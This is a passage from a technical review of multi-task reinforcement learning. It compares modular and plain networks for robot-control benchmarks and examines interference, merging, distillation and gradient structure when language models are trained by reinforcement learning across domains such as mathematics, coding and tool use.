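PaCo stores K complete sets of parameters, θ₁ to θ_K, and gives task i a short list of mixing numbers, wᵢ₁ to wᵢ_K. The network for that task has the weights

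θ(i) = wᵢ₁θ₁ + … + wᵢ_Kθ_K

With two sets, the drawer-opening network could be 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ and the drawer-closing network 0.3θ₁ + 0.7θ₂. Training on opening changes both shared sets but does not change the mixing numbers for closing. The version that Li and colleagues counted used 5 sets for 10 tasks and 20 sets for 50, so each task could not have its own set.

MOORE forces the outputs of its expert subnetworks to be at right angles to one another, so that no two experts provide the same information. It then combines these outputs using separate weights for each task. One version uses four experts for 10 tasks and six experts for 50 tasks.

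Joshi and colleagues compared these designs with their plain PPO agent. The table gives success rates in percent on the Meta-World tasks and the average share of the course completed on the easy parkour tasks.

| Design | MT10 | MT50 | Parkour, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.5 | 63.3 | 80.4 |
| Separate heads | 85.2 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Soft Modularization | 83.0 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| PaCo | 84.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 |
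| MOORE, shared head | 84.6 | 66.3 | 64.6 |
| MOORE, separate heads | 86.9 | 79.5 | not reported |

All of the divided networks beat the plain one on MT50, but none does on MT10 or the easy parkour courses. On MT50, MOORE leads the plain network by 16 points with separate heads but by only three with a shared head, so most of its lead depends on the separate heads. On the hard parkour courses, PaCo is the only divided network that beats the plain one, by about four points.

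Joshi and colleagues suggest that the designs do well on MT50 because they help the tasks share knowledge, and that this helps only when the tasks are diverse enough. If so, the gain comes from better sharing rather than less sharing, but their experiment does not distinguish between the two.

Finer divisions have not clearly done better. *T3S* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives each task a mask that scales every shared feature by a number between 0 and 1, and also trains more often on hard tasks. With varied goals, its agent scored 80% on ten tasks, compared with 75% for CAGrad, which gives no task its own features. On 50 tasks, it scored slightly lower than CAGrad, 65% to 67%. These differences are uncertain because each method had only three runs.

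### A plain network of the same size

Divided networks often have more parameters than the plain networks researchers compare them with. In the implementation that Li and colleagues counted, MOORE has 10.4 million parameters for 50 tasks and PaCo has 33.9 million, compared with 2.0 million for a plain network with separate heads. Network size also complicates the results of *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), which builds a model of the environment from several experts. It performs better with more experts, but adding experts both leaves each one with fewer tasks and increases the number of parameters.

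In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean and colleagues tested whether size alone explained the advantage. They trained Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE with SAC on MT10 and MT50. They then widened a simple network with three hidden layers until its actor and critic had about as many parameters as each of these designs, but no more. Over ten runs, the widened network matched or beat the specialized design of the same size.

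The "plain" network in this experiment still had some task-specific weights, because it kept a separate head for each task. To compare the architectures alone, McLean and colleagues left out the extra training techniques that accompany Soft Modularization and PaCo. PaCo, for example, normally resets some weights and ignores some losses to keep training stable. The experiment therefore shows that the more elaborate divisions were unnecessary on these benchmarks, though the complete methods might have done better.

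Making the network still wider brought further gains, but with diminishing returns. A fourth hidden layer gave no improvement over three.

McLean and colleagues also varied the widths of the actor and critic separately on MT10. Their reference agent had 1,024 units in each hidden layer of both networks. Performance changed little when they shrank only the actor, to 400 or even 200 units per layer, but fell substantially when they shrank only the critic. They suggest that the critic needs more capacity because it has to estimate values for every task. This fits Li and colleagues' diagnosis that the problems with joint training arise mainly in the critic.

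McLean and colleagues also counted dormant neurons, units that have become almost inactive, as a sign that a network was losing plasticity, its ability to keep learning. After training on ten tasks, wider networks had more dormant neurons, although they also had higher success rates. After training on 50 tasks, even the largest networks had almost none. A third set, of 25 tasks, helped confirm that large networks keep more of their units active when they train on more tasks.

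McLean and colleagues speculate that a large network trained on only ten tasks can assign neurons to particular tasks and leave others unused, whereas one trained on 50 tasks uses all its neurons. A count of dormant neurons cannot show whether the active ones serve one task or many. Still, adding tasks had a benefit here that the usual account of interference leaves out.

### Scaling the critic further

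Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) scaled critics up to a billion parameters in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*. Their experiments covered 283 control tasks, including robot manipulation, humanoid movement and Atari games. Simply enlarging an ordinary SAC critic worsened performance in tests on nine humanoid tasks, unlike in McLean and colleagues' experiments on Meta-World. Once the critics had normalized layers and shortcut connections between those layers, enlarging them steadily improved performance.

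They combined this design with two other changes. First, the critic divided each task's rewards by the highest return so far and then sorted returns into bins, much as Grigsby and colleagues' critic did. Second, each task had an embedding, a short list of numbers that the network learned during training and received as its task input. They trained agents with every combination of the three changes and calculated each change's average contribution. The larger, normalized critic accounted for about 62% of the improvement.

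This study also compares joint agents with specialists of the same design. On the nine humanoid tasks, a joint agent with task embeddings did better than the specialists at every network size tested. A version with a separate output layer for each task did better than the specialists only above a certain size, and never matched the version with embeddings. Every joint agent had as many environment steps per task as a specialist. These results count against both the first premise and the fourth, since joint training helped on average and separate output layers did worse than a shared one.

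Scores also rose with the number of training tasks. Nauman and colleagues trained agents on three, six or nine of the humanoid tasks and scored them all on the same three. The gains from adding tasks were clearest for the largest networks. In another comparison, specialists stopped improving at around 64 million parameters, while joint agents kept improving beyond 250 million. As with EZ-M, shared knowledge of how the humanoid's body moves could explain these gains without a goal-general optimizer.

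Gradient conflict became less frequent as the networks grew. That could mean that large networks share more effectively or that they have more room to keep tasks apart.

Nauman and colleagues also tested how well a trained network could handle new tasks with its weights fixed. The network had learned to control a simulated hand manipulating 85 differently shaped objects, and they gave it 29 new ones. They tried embeddings from the training tasks and used 300 steps of experience to choose one for the new objects. The hand succeeded more than 90% of the time. But the new objects required familiar kinds of movement, so the network may simply have reused a learned response.

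### When separation wins at equal size

The best evidence for dividing a network comes from *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Each agent is a transformer, the kind of network most language models use, and learns to predict the actions in recordings of earlier attempts at up to 160 simulated control tasks. The agents have no critic, so badly scaled value estimates cannot explain any interference.

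A plain transformer's average score fell as the number of tasks rose from ten to 160, most steeply below about 40 tasks. Kong and colleagues drew different sets of tasks for different runs, so the larger sets probably did not just contain harder tasks. Enlarging the network beyond 20 million parameters did not meaningfully improve performance.

They then built a divided network and trained it in three stages. First, they trained a shared backbone on all the tasks. Next, they froze the backbone and added 40 experts, each trained on its own group of about four tasks. Finally, they froze the experts too and trained a router, which sets the weight of each expert at each moment. The table shows normalized scores on 160 tasks for networks with about 174 million parameters.

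| Network and training | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 71.7 |
| Experts, with everything trained together from the start | 71.9 |
| Experts and router trained together on all tasks, with a frozen backbone | 67.3 |
| Experts trained on random groups of tasks | 76.7 |
| Experts trained on groups chosen by gradient similarity | 78.2 |

With ten tasks, the experts scored only about one point more than the large plain network. With 160 tasks, they led by five to six and a half points at the same size. Neither the critic nor a shortage of parameters explains the whole difference, so separation during training evidently helped.

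Random groups gave most of the gain. If incompatible goals had been the main problem, the choice of groups should have mattered more. Kong and colleagues conclude that each expert benefits from having fewer tasks to learn. The backbone still mattered. They got the best results after 400,000 steps of shared training and did worse after 200,000, when the backbone had not yet learned enough of what the tasks had in common. They think the limits of this shared knowledge partly explain why adding more experts eventually stopped helping.

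Learning from recordings may be unusually sensitive to the mixture of tasks. Nauman and colleagues also trained their agent on recordings of 80 tasks with 12 robot bodies, and it did nearly 20% worse than when it collected its own experience. The advantage of Kong and colleagues' experts may therefore not carry over to agents that learn by trial and error.

### How small a network can be

TOPPO's results are hard to reconcile with a simple claim that larger networks perform better. Its actor and critic have 717,000 parameters in total, yet it averages 90.9% on MT50, compared with 88.9% for the largest version of ARS, which has about 16.3 million. On the ten worst tasks, TOPPO scores 56.5%. The best published competitor that Li and colleagues list, another version of ARS with about 16.1 million parameters, scores 29.3%. Both versions of ARS use SAC.

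Part of the difference in size comes from how it is counted. SAC uses two critics and keeps a slowly updated copy of each, and Li and colleagues include these copies because they occupy memory. Without the copies, the gap would shrink from 23-fold to roughly 14-fold, which is still large.

TOPPO's actor has only about 360,000 parameters, yet it can store behavior that succeeds on most of the 50 tasks. A larger SAC agent averages 48%, but its actor is therefore unlikely to be too small for the necessary skills. The agent did not learn them in training. Plain PPO reaches 78.5% with a network almost the same size as TOPPO's, so the choice of algorithm also makes a large difference.

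These findings are consistent with McLean and colleagues' result that wider critics help. A wide critic may have enough features for the hard tasks even when easy ones dominate its training, while a small critic may need balanced training. Li and colleagues did not combine their method with larger networks, so it might still improve with size. On Meta-World, at least, extra capacity and balanced training both seem to address the problem of a badly trained critic, but balancing needs far fewer weights.

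### What imposed modules can show

Several of the most successful remedies do not separate the tasks. TOPPO gives each task its own PopArt scale and its own amount of random variation in the actions, but they all share the actor's and critic's hidden layers. Joshi and colleagues' agent without a critic does not separate the tasks either, and Nauman and colleagues got better results with embeddings than with separate heads. Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim about control agents. A weaker version holds, because separation helps in some settings, such as MTBench's 50 tasks and Kong and colleagues' 160.

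An agent built from 40 experts may contain 40 specialists because its designers assigned each expert its tasks. This does not show that a plain network would divide itself in the same way, or that it would fail to develop a common procedure.

Kong and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this point directly. When they trained the experts, backbone and router together from the start, the network had the parts it needed for the better solution but did not find the useful division. It scored no higher than a plain network, and gradient conflict was worse within its experts than in the plain network's corresponding layers. Ordinary joint training also failed to preserve the division. After the experts had learned from separate groups, letting them continue to learn while the router trained on all the tasks reduced the score to 71.9.

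Separate modules also do not rule out a common planner. In a network with one head for opening the drawer and another for closing it, the shared layers could still predict how the drawer will move, compare possible plans and pass the best one to the right head, which would only turn it into movements. Better performance with separate heads would be compatible with this arrangement, and also with a network that does no planning.

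## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in several domains

Premise 5 of the reconstructed argument extends the pattern of interference from robot arms to larger systems, including language models. Developers now routinely train one language model by reinforcement learning in several domains (families of tasks), such as mathematics, coding and using software tools.

### How the setting differs from robot control

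For a language model, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. A robot agent on Meta-World usually starts reinforcement learning with random weights, whereas a language model has already learned to predict enormous amounts of text, including mathematics and code. The language model therefore starts with a good deal of ability that its training domains share.

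The model also receives its goals in words, and unlike Meta-World's task labels, a written request can describe a new task. In most of the research, a program checks the model's output and assigns the reward. A mathematical answer might earn 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, and code might earn 1 if it passes every test.

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that trains the model without a critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a checker scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Some versions divide this difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

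If 4 of 16 answers are correct, for example, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. GRPO has no critic whose value estimates a few tasks could dominate, so any interference must have another source.

### Five domains in one model

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *To Mix or To Merge*, compared a jointly trained language model with specialists. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, on 14 million example answers. They then used GRPO to train five specialists from it, one each for mathematics, coding, science, following detailed instructions, and acting as an agent that calls software tools. They trained each specialist for 400 steps and a joint model for 1,000 steps on a mixture of all five datasets, or about 200 steps per domain.

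They also combined the specialists into a single model in two ways. Merging combines the specialists' weight changes without further training. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialist for that domain gives to each token. The table gives scores in percent. The "specialist" column gives each specialist's score in its own domain only.

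| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist | Joint model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: AIME 2024 | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| Mathematics: AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Coding: LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| Coding: LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| Science: HLE | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
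| Instructions: IFEval | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Instructions: IFBench | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| Tool use: BFCL v3 | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |

The joint model beat the specialists on six of the nine benchmarks, with about half as much training in each domain. It averaged 61.2, compared with 60.2 for the specialists and 61.6 for the distilled model. Training the joint model took 10,051 GPU-hours, 58.3% of the 17,230 needed to train the specialists and distill them. When the researchers trained each specialist for only 200 steps and then merged them, the merged model averaged 57.0.

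Training in one of the three reasoning domains (mathematics, coding and science) usually improved performance in the others. The mathematics specialist even scored higher than the science specialist on GPQA-Diamond (58.5% against 53.8%). Training only on instructions raised the AIME 2024 score from 56.0% to 67.8%.

The results were different for tool use, where none of the other four specialists improved by more than a point. But the joint model used tools slightly better than the tool-use specialist did, and merging that specialist with the coding specialist raised its score from 59.1% to 62.3%. Wang and colleagues note that the other domains have no tool calls or repeated exchanges with an environment. Training on them cannot teach a model to use tools, but it can apparently improve a model that already knows how. One would expect this if the domains draw on some common ability and each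 also needs its own skills.

Within mathematics, joint training improved results on some problems and worsened them on others, and the benchmark score shows only the net effect. The models attempted each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025 64 times. According to the paper's text, the joint model did better than the mathematics specialist on 16 problems, worse on 11 and the same on three, but the accuracies in the appendix give 12 better, nine worse and nine tied. Most of the gain comes from four problems, on which success rose by between 21 and 50 percentage points. On the other 26, the joint model was about two points worse on average.

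Benchmark scores can also fail to show a loss of ability. Wang and colleagues asked each model to judge whether its own written reasoning supported a correct answer. The model scored 83.3% before reinforcement learning. The merged and distilled models scored 82.3% and 81.0%, but the joint model scored only 58.1%, which the researchers take as a sign of interference. The comparison is rough, because each model judged different reasoning and the researchers counted any unreadable verdict as negative.

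### Training in sequence

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) report less favorable results in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and open-ended chat, and added instruction following in some experiments. A program checked the mathematical answers, and a reward model scored the quality of the chat.

In one set of experiments, the researchers trained Qwen on chat and mathematics in sequence, and its performance in the first domain fell during training on the second. When chat came first, Qwen's final chat average was about 7 points below that of a chat specialist. When mathematics came first, the drop in mathematics was under 2 points.

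Earlier training also limited what the model learned later, a problem that Cai and colleagues call "reasoning rigidity". A model trained on mathematics before chat scored 9.6 points below the chat specialist on chat, whereas one trained on chat before mathematics scored only 1.3 points below the mathematics specialist on mathematics. They trace the difference to entropy, which measures how varied a model's outputs are. Training on mathematics usually lowers entropy, and training on chat raises it. A model with less varied outputs tries fewer alternatives, so later training has less to reinforce.

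Starting with chat worked better for Qwen in both domains. For Llama, the same order reduced the chat average to about zero, compared with 31 in the reverse order, so neither order is generally safe.

### Training on mathematics and chat together

Cai and colleagues also trained a Qwen model on equal parts mathematics and chat, with as much practice in each as a specialist received. The joint model averaged 58.9 in mathematics and 38.0 in chat, while the specialists averaged about 61.7 and 47.9. Even when mathematics made up 90% of the mixture, the joint model scored below the mathematics specialist in mathematics. The equal mixture's lower scores are negative transfer by the definition used for robot agents, and unequal practice cannot explain them.

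However, the loss in chat was concentrated in one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. The joint model scored 26.2 on it, while an earlier model trained only on chat, whose average equals the chat specialist's, scored 57.2. On the other two chat benchmarks, the joint model scored 47.1 and 40.7, and the earlier model scored 44.7 and 41.7.

The researchers found that gradients from different domains often conflicted, so they applied PCGrad separately to each module of the network, such as an attention block. This raised Qwen's average over 11 benchmarks from 40.4 to 44.9 and Llama's from 25.9 to 30.2. Ordinary PCGrad, which is applied to the whole gradient, did almost as well, reaching 44.2 and 30.1. The gap was larger when Llama trained on three domains, with scores of 32.6 for the module-by-module method, 30.3 for ordinary PCGrad and 27.3 for the plain mixture.

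About two-thirds of Qwen's improvement came from AlpacaEval 2. But its chat average rose to 50.6, above the specialist's, while the two domains still shared every weight. Evidently, one network could hold both skills despite the losses.

### Unequal gradients without equal learning

PCGrad may have helped by rebalancing the domains, as Kurin and colleagues suggested it did in robot control. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found an imbalance between tasks' gradients in language models. They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO and sampled every task equally often. One experiment used coding, a number puzzle, mathematical problems and questions about financial tables. The other used three mathematical tasks of differing difficulty.

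The squared length of the coding gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient. Within mathematics, the squared length of the gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder problems. The lengths themselves therefore differed by factors of up to about four and six. These ratios are close to the imbalance that Li and colleagues found in a robot's actor and far below the one they found in its critic.

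The experiments showed no relationship across tasks between larger gradients and more learning. Such a relationship might have justified the larger gradients. Reward rose less for coding than for most other tasks, and arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. Sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons.

They found that none of the factors they examined, which were rewards, advantages and the lengths of prompts and answers, explained the differences between tasks. When Cai and colleagues normalized the advantages within each domain, Qwen's average reached only 41.9. If advantages do not determine the relative size of the gradients, normalizing them may have left much of the imbalance in place.

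Wu, Samanta and colleagues did not train models on single tasks for comparison, so they did not show that joint training hurt performance on any task. They did identify a way it could. A learning rate low enough for arithmetic may be too low for harder problems, even though the two hardly have incompatible goals.

### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is partly due to the order of training. Some of the losses that Cai and colleagues report come from forgetting. Wang and colleagues' joint model avoided forgetting because it was trained on every domain until the end.

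Training on mathematics, coding and science rewards long, careful reasoning toward an answer that a program can check. Training on chat rewards varied, appealing prose, as judged by a model, and shifts the entropy of the trained model's outputs in the opposite direction from the other three. Transfer between mathematics and coding is therefore weak evidence about transfer between mathematics and chat.

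Averaging the weights of specialist models was a weak baseline. When Cai and colleagues merged specialists this way, the resulting Qwen model scored only 6.9 on chat. Wang and colleagues tried six merging methods, and plain averaging did much worse than the other five. Its mean score over their nine benchmarks was 53.7, while the others scored between 60.2 and 61.0.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare merging, joint training and distillation more evenly in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*. They trained specialists in the same five domains as Wang and colleagues, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives each method's average score over eight benchmarks, its scores on two of them, and its total compute, including the training of any specialists it needs.

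| Method | Average, 4B | Average, 8B | AIME 2026, 8B | IFBench, 4B | GPU-hours, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 63.9 | 53.8 | 39.9 | 49.0 | 5,220 |
| Merged weights | 63.7 | 53.7 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 5,220 |
| Joint training | 62.3 | 54.6 | 47.2 | 39.8 | 3,042 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 53.2 | 41.0 | 47.3 | 5,960 |

The averages are close, but some individual benchmarks show large differences. At 8 billion parameters, the joint model beat the mathematics specialist by 7.3 points on AIME 2026, even though it was trained on only 25,800 mathematics prompts, compared with the specialist's 38,400. At 4 billion parameters, the joint model scored 9.2 points below the specialist on IFBench, a test of instruction following.

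That shortfall arose because the joint model saw fewer instruction prompts than the specialist, as instruction following made up 19% of its training mixture. When the researchers plotted performance against the number of instruction prompts seen, the joint model closely followed the specialist, so training on the other domains had neither helped nor noticeably harmed it. Comparing the models only at the end of training would have made the shortfall look like interference.

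Training the 4-billion-parameter model only on instruction following lowered its tool-use score by 9.8 points, and the drop grew as training continued. But the joint model, which was trained on both, scored 71.3 on tool use, close to the 72.2 scored by the model trained only on tool use.

The starting model may matter too. Wang and colleagues' joint model scored 61.2% on IFBench, against 59.5% for their specialist, with the same share of instruction prompts in the mixture. They started from a base model and fine-tuned it themselves, whereas Wu, Yang and colleagues used models that Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning may have affected how much the domains helped one another.

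Results from smaller comparisons are just as mixed. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on four domains together performed worse than models trained on each domain separately. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) reports that joint training slightly improved performance on two puzzles, sudoku and mastermind, but worsened it on a telecom task. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between merged, specialist and jointly trained agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps. The agents completed only 12% to 16% of the tasks, so the test could not have detected a small effect.

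### What developers do

Developers have not settled on one approach, but several train on all domains together to avoid interference. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training in several stages, each of which mixes reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks in proportions that are adjusted from stage to stage. It reports that training on the domains in sequence causes negative transfer, in which gains in one domain reduce performance in those trained earlier.

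*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports steady gains from training in 21 environments at once, and severe losses on other benchmarks after training in only one. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) also mixes domains because a model trained only on mathematics may get worse at coding or following instructions. It reports that combining different kinds of reward makes stable training harder, but that the developers obtained gains in every domain without retuning their settings for the mixture.

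These reports complicate premise 4, the claim that successful remedies keep the tasks apart. In each case, training on one domain alone damaged abilities the model already had, and the remedy was to train on the other domains as well.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model trained mostly in stages, but one stage combined science questions, tool use and structured output. Its developers saw no loss of performance from mixing these three. They also mixed them because the answers were of similar length and took a similar time to check, which reduced the hardware's idle time.

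Other developers train specialist models and then distill them into one. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

Their reasons need not involve interference. Beam's developers, for example, value being able to train and evaluate each expert independently before combining them. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), also from November, supports the argument more directly. The model's developers considered joint reinforcement learning with a carefully tuned balance of domains, but found it hard to get good performance in all of them, so they chose distillation.

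Distillation also has a limit, because the student learns to imitate the specialists and gets no reward for surpassing them. Solar Open 2's developers deliberately accepted this limit. In Wu, Yang and colleagues' experiments, the distilled model made at least 70% of its total gain in the first third of training, then leveled off near the specialists' performance.

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports the same plateau on four tasks, while joint reinforcement learning continued to improve slowly. Its method uses rewards to improve the student and amplifies the part of each update that matches what the specialist learned. The resulting model averaged 58.8, against 47.7 for joint reinforcement learning and 44.7 for the specialists, and it beat the specialist on every task.

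Separate training runs are therefore one of the successful remedies, as premise 4 says. But only the specialists are trained separately. The finished model handles every domain with one set of weights and little or no loss of performance, so any difficulty lies in learning the skills together.

### Does a larger model suffer less?

Premise 5 also requires interference to persist as models grow. As with large control networks, a decline in interference could mean either that the model shares more effectively across domains or that it has more capacity to keep them separate.

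Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, come closest to varying model size alone. They used two base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, predicting the behavior of programs, and questions about tables. From each base model, they trained a separate model on each domain's problems and another on all 18,000.

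At both sizes, the joint model matched or beat the single-domain models on most benchmarks, and Cheng and colleagues saw no strong sign of interference. Models also improved at mathematics, coding and science when trained only on other domains. For logic, program prediction and tables, the models mostly needed training in the same domain to improve, which the researchers attribute to these domains being rarer in the pretraining text. Training on other domains did modestly improve the larger model's performance on tables.

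The experiment compared only two model sizes, and the smaller model already showed little interference, so interference could not fall much further in the larger one. Nobody appears to have trained language models across a range of sizes with the same data and method and measured interference between domains at each size, as Nauman and colleagues did for gradient conflict in control agents.

Research on interference between individual problems points in both directions. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, treat each mathematical problem as a task with its own reward. Suppose the model takes a small training step on answer y to problem x. The log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ then changes by approximately

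η K A

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. If K is negative, reinforcing a correct answer to one problem makes the correct answer to the other less likely.

In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, average accuracy rose during training, but the model became less likely to produce correct answers it had found before training. After about 300 steps, it solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the original model did. The researchers explain that GRPO can reinforce only answers the model produces, so training is dominated by problems it already solves often. They report that the interference was worse in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1.5 billion.

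Cheng and colleagues' results suggest the opposite trend. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter joint model lost its advantage over the original model once both had 64 attempts at each problem, while the 32-billion-parameter model kept its advantage at every number of attempts tested. The two studies used different models, data and size ranges, and neither isolates the cause of the difference.

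Wu, Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models differed in more than size, because the smaller one was a later version and started with higher scores. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found no clear tendency for larger models to carry gains over to domains outside their training, and several did this worse than smaller ones. But this result concerns generalization, and a model could generalize poorly even if its training domains didn't harm one another.

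KMed-31B and Cheng and colleagues' larger model are almost the same size. The developers of one struggled to balance its domains, while joint training of the other caused no obvious trouble. At around 30 billion parameters, the domains and the training method can still determine whether interference is a problem.

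## What weights and activations show about shared computation

Performance scores do not show how a network carries out its tasks, so researchers have also looked inside trained networks. Some measure which weights change when a network trains on a task, and others measure which parts of the network it uses to perform the task. The results can differ, and only the second kind of measurement can show whether two tasks share a procedure.

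In an invented example, the drawer network has two weights that both start at 0, and the loss on opening is (w₁ − 1)² + w₂². Training on opening changes only w₁, from 0 to 1, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0. Training on closing then changes only w₂, from 0 to 1, which raises the loss on opening back to 1. The two updates are at right angles because they change different weights, but they still interfere because opening depends on w₂ staying at 0, even though training on opening never changed w₂.

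A network could also use one planner for both tasks while training on each task changes only a few weights specific to that task, such as those that encode the drawer's target position. Comparing the weight changes would then suggest two separate skills.

### Small updates at right angles

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on mathematics, science, coding and logic puzzles, then subtracted the original weights from the trained ones to get an update for each domain.

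Reinforcement learning changed the parameters much less than supervised fine-tuning did. Its updates had an average length of about 0.03, compared with 7.4, and changed only about 20% of the parameters by more than 0.00001, compared with 93%. The cosine between two domains' updates averaged about 0.00001 under reinforcement learning. Under supervised fine-tuning, the cosine had a magnitude of about 0.1 or more, and some pairs of updates pointed in opposite directions.

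The paper attributes this difference partly to GRPO's advantages, which sum to zero across the answers to a prompt. If a weight change would make all these answers more likely by the same amount, its effects cancel out and training does not favor it. Supervised fine-tuning has no such cancellation, because it pushes the model toward answers that the model did not generate.

The paper uses this to derive an upper limit on the dot product of two domains' gradients. The limit depends on how much the gradients vary among the model's answers to a single prompt. It helps explain why a step on one domain has little effect on another, but not why the gradients are at right angles, because two short gradients have a small dot product even if they point in the same direction.

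Chance alone would also produce cosines near zero. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and typically has a size of about 1/√d. For a billion dimensions that is about 0.00003, slightly more than the researchers measured. The comparison is rough because they used low-rank updates, which change each weight matrix only by the product of two much thinner matrices. Such updates cannot point in every direction, so the true chance level may differ. Even so, a near-zero cosine does not show whether the domains share any structure. A useful control would be to train two copies of the model on different problems from the same domain. If their updates were also nearly orthogonal, orthogonality could not be a sign of separate skills.

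### Adding and removing updates

If the updates do not interfere, it should be possible to train on each domain separately and add the updates together. The researchers tried this with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this time without the low-rank restriction. The summed models kept 94% and 95% of the specialists' scores. Summing the updates from supervised fine-tuning kept only about two-thirds of the specialists' scores and left both models worse than before training.

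The reinforcement learning results look weaker when measured as gains over the original model, which already scored well. The summed updates kept about 71% of the specialists' average gain in the smaller model and about half in the larger one. Nearly orthogonal updates therefore still interfered with one another, though far less than those from supervised fine-tuning. A short extra round of training, on 5% as many examples, more than made up the loss.

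The researchers also left one update at a time out of the sum. The table gives the smaller model's scores in percent.

| Domain | Original model | All four updates | Without this domain's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.0 | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| Science | 34.9 | 48.0 | 37.5 |
| Logic | 31.0 | 39.0 | 30.0 |
| Coding | 15.0 | 18.4 | 13.1 |

Without its own update, each domain's score fell back to within three points of the original model's, while the other domains' scores rose by 0.6 points on average. This is good evidence that what the model learned from one domain's rewards can be separated from what it learned from the others', but weaker evidence about what happens when the model runs. The original model solved 82% of the mathematics problems before any of this training, so it already had most of the machinery, which the updates hardly changed.

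The domains were not fully independent. In the low-rank experiments, training on mathematics alone raised the science score from 34.9% to 42.5%. Training on one domain can evidently improve performance in another even when the cosine between their updates is near zero.

### Damage without conflicting gradients

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The model lost much of its mathematical ability during the later training, so they briefly retrained it on mathematics. Each column of the table gives the scores after one more stage.

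| Test | Original | Coding | Mathematics | Question answering | Creative writing | Refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.2 | 59.6 | 66.5 | 59.9 | 57.7 | 66.0 |
| Coding | 29.6 | 52.7 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 51.1 |
| Question answering | 60.6 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| Creative writing | 82.4 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 86.0 |

Three-quarters of the drop in mathematics performance came during training on question answering. But when Ding and colleagues trained the original model on question answering alone, its mathematics score rose from 43.2 to 55.3. The same training thus improved mathematics performance in the original model but reduced it after mathematics training. So a fixed incompatibility between the two domains' goals cannot by itself explain the harm.

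Gradient conflict across the whole model does not explain the loss either. In a separate run on all four domains together, the cosine between the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero throughout. The two gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and consistently agreed in others, which canceled out in the total.

The weight changes were again small and sparse. In models trained on one domain each, between 77% and 89% of the parameters changed by less than 0.0000001. In each layer, the researchers picked out the 10% of neurons that each domain's training had changed most and the 10% that were most active when the model worked on each domain. They measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in at least one. The last column of the table converts this overlap into the approximate share of each set that also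 belongs to the other.

| Sets of neurons | Overlap | Share in common |
|---|---|---|
| Two random sets | 0.05 | 10% |
| Most changed, any two domains | Below 0.19 | Below 32% |
| Most active, creative writing and another domain | 0.26–0.30 | 42–46% |
| Most active, mathematics and question answering | 0.515 | 68% |

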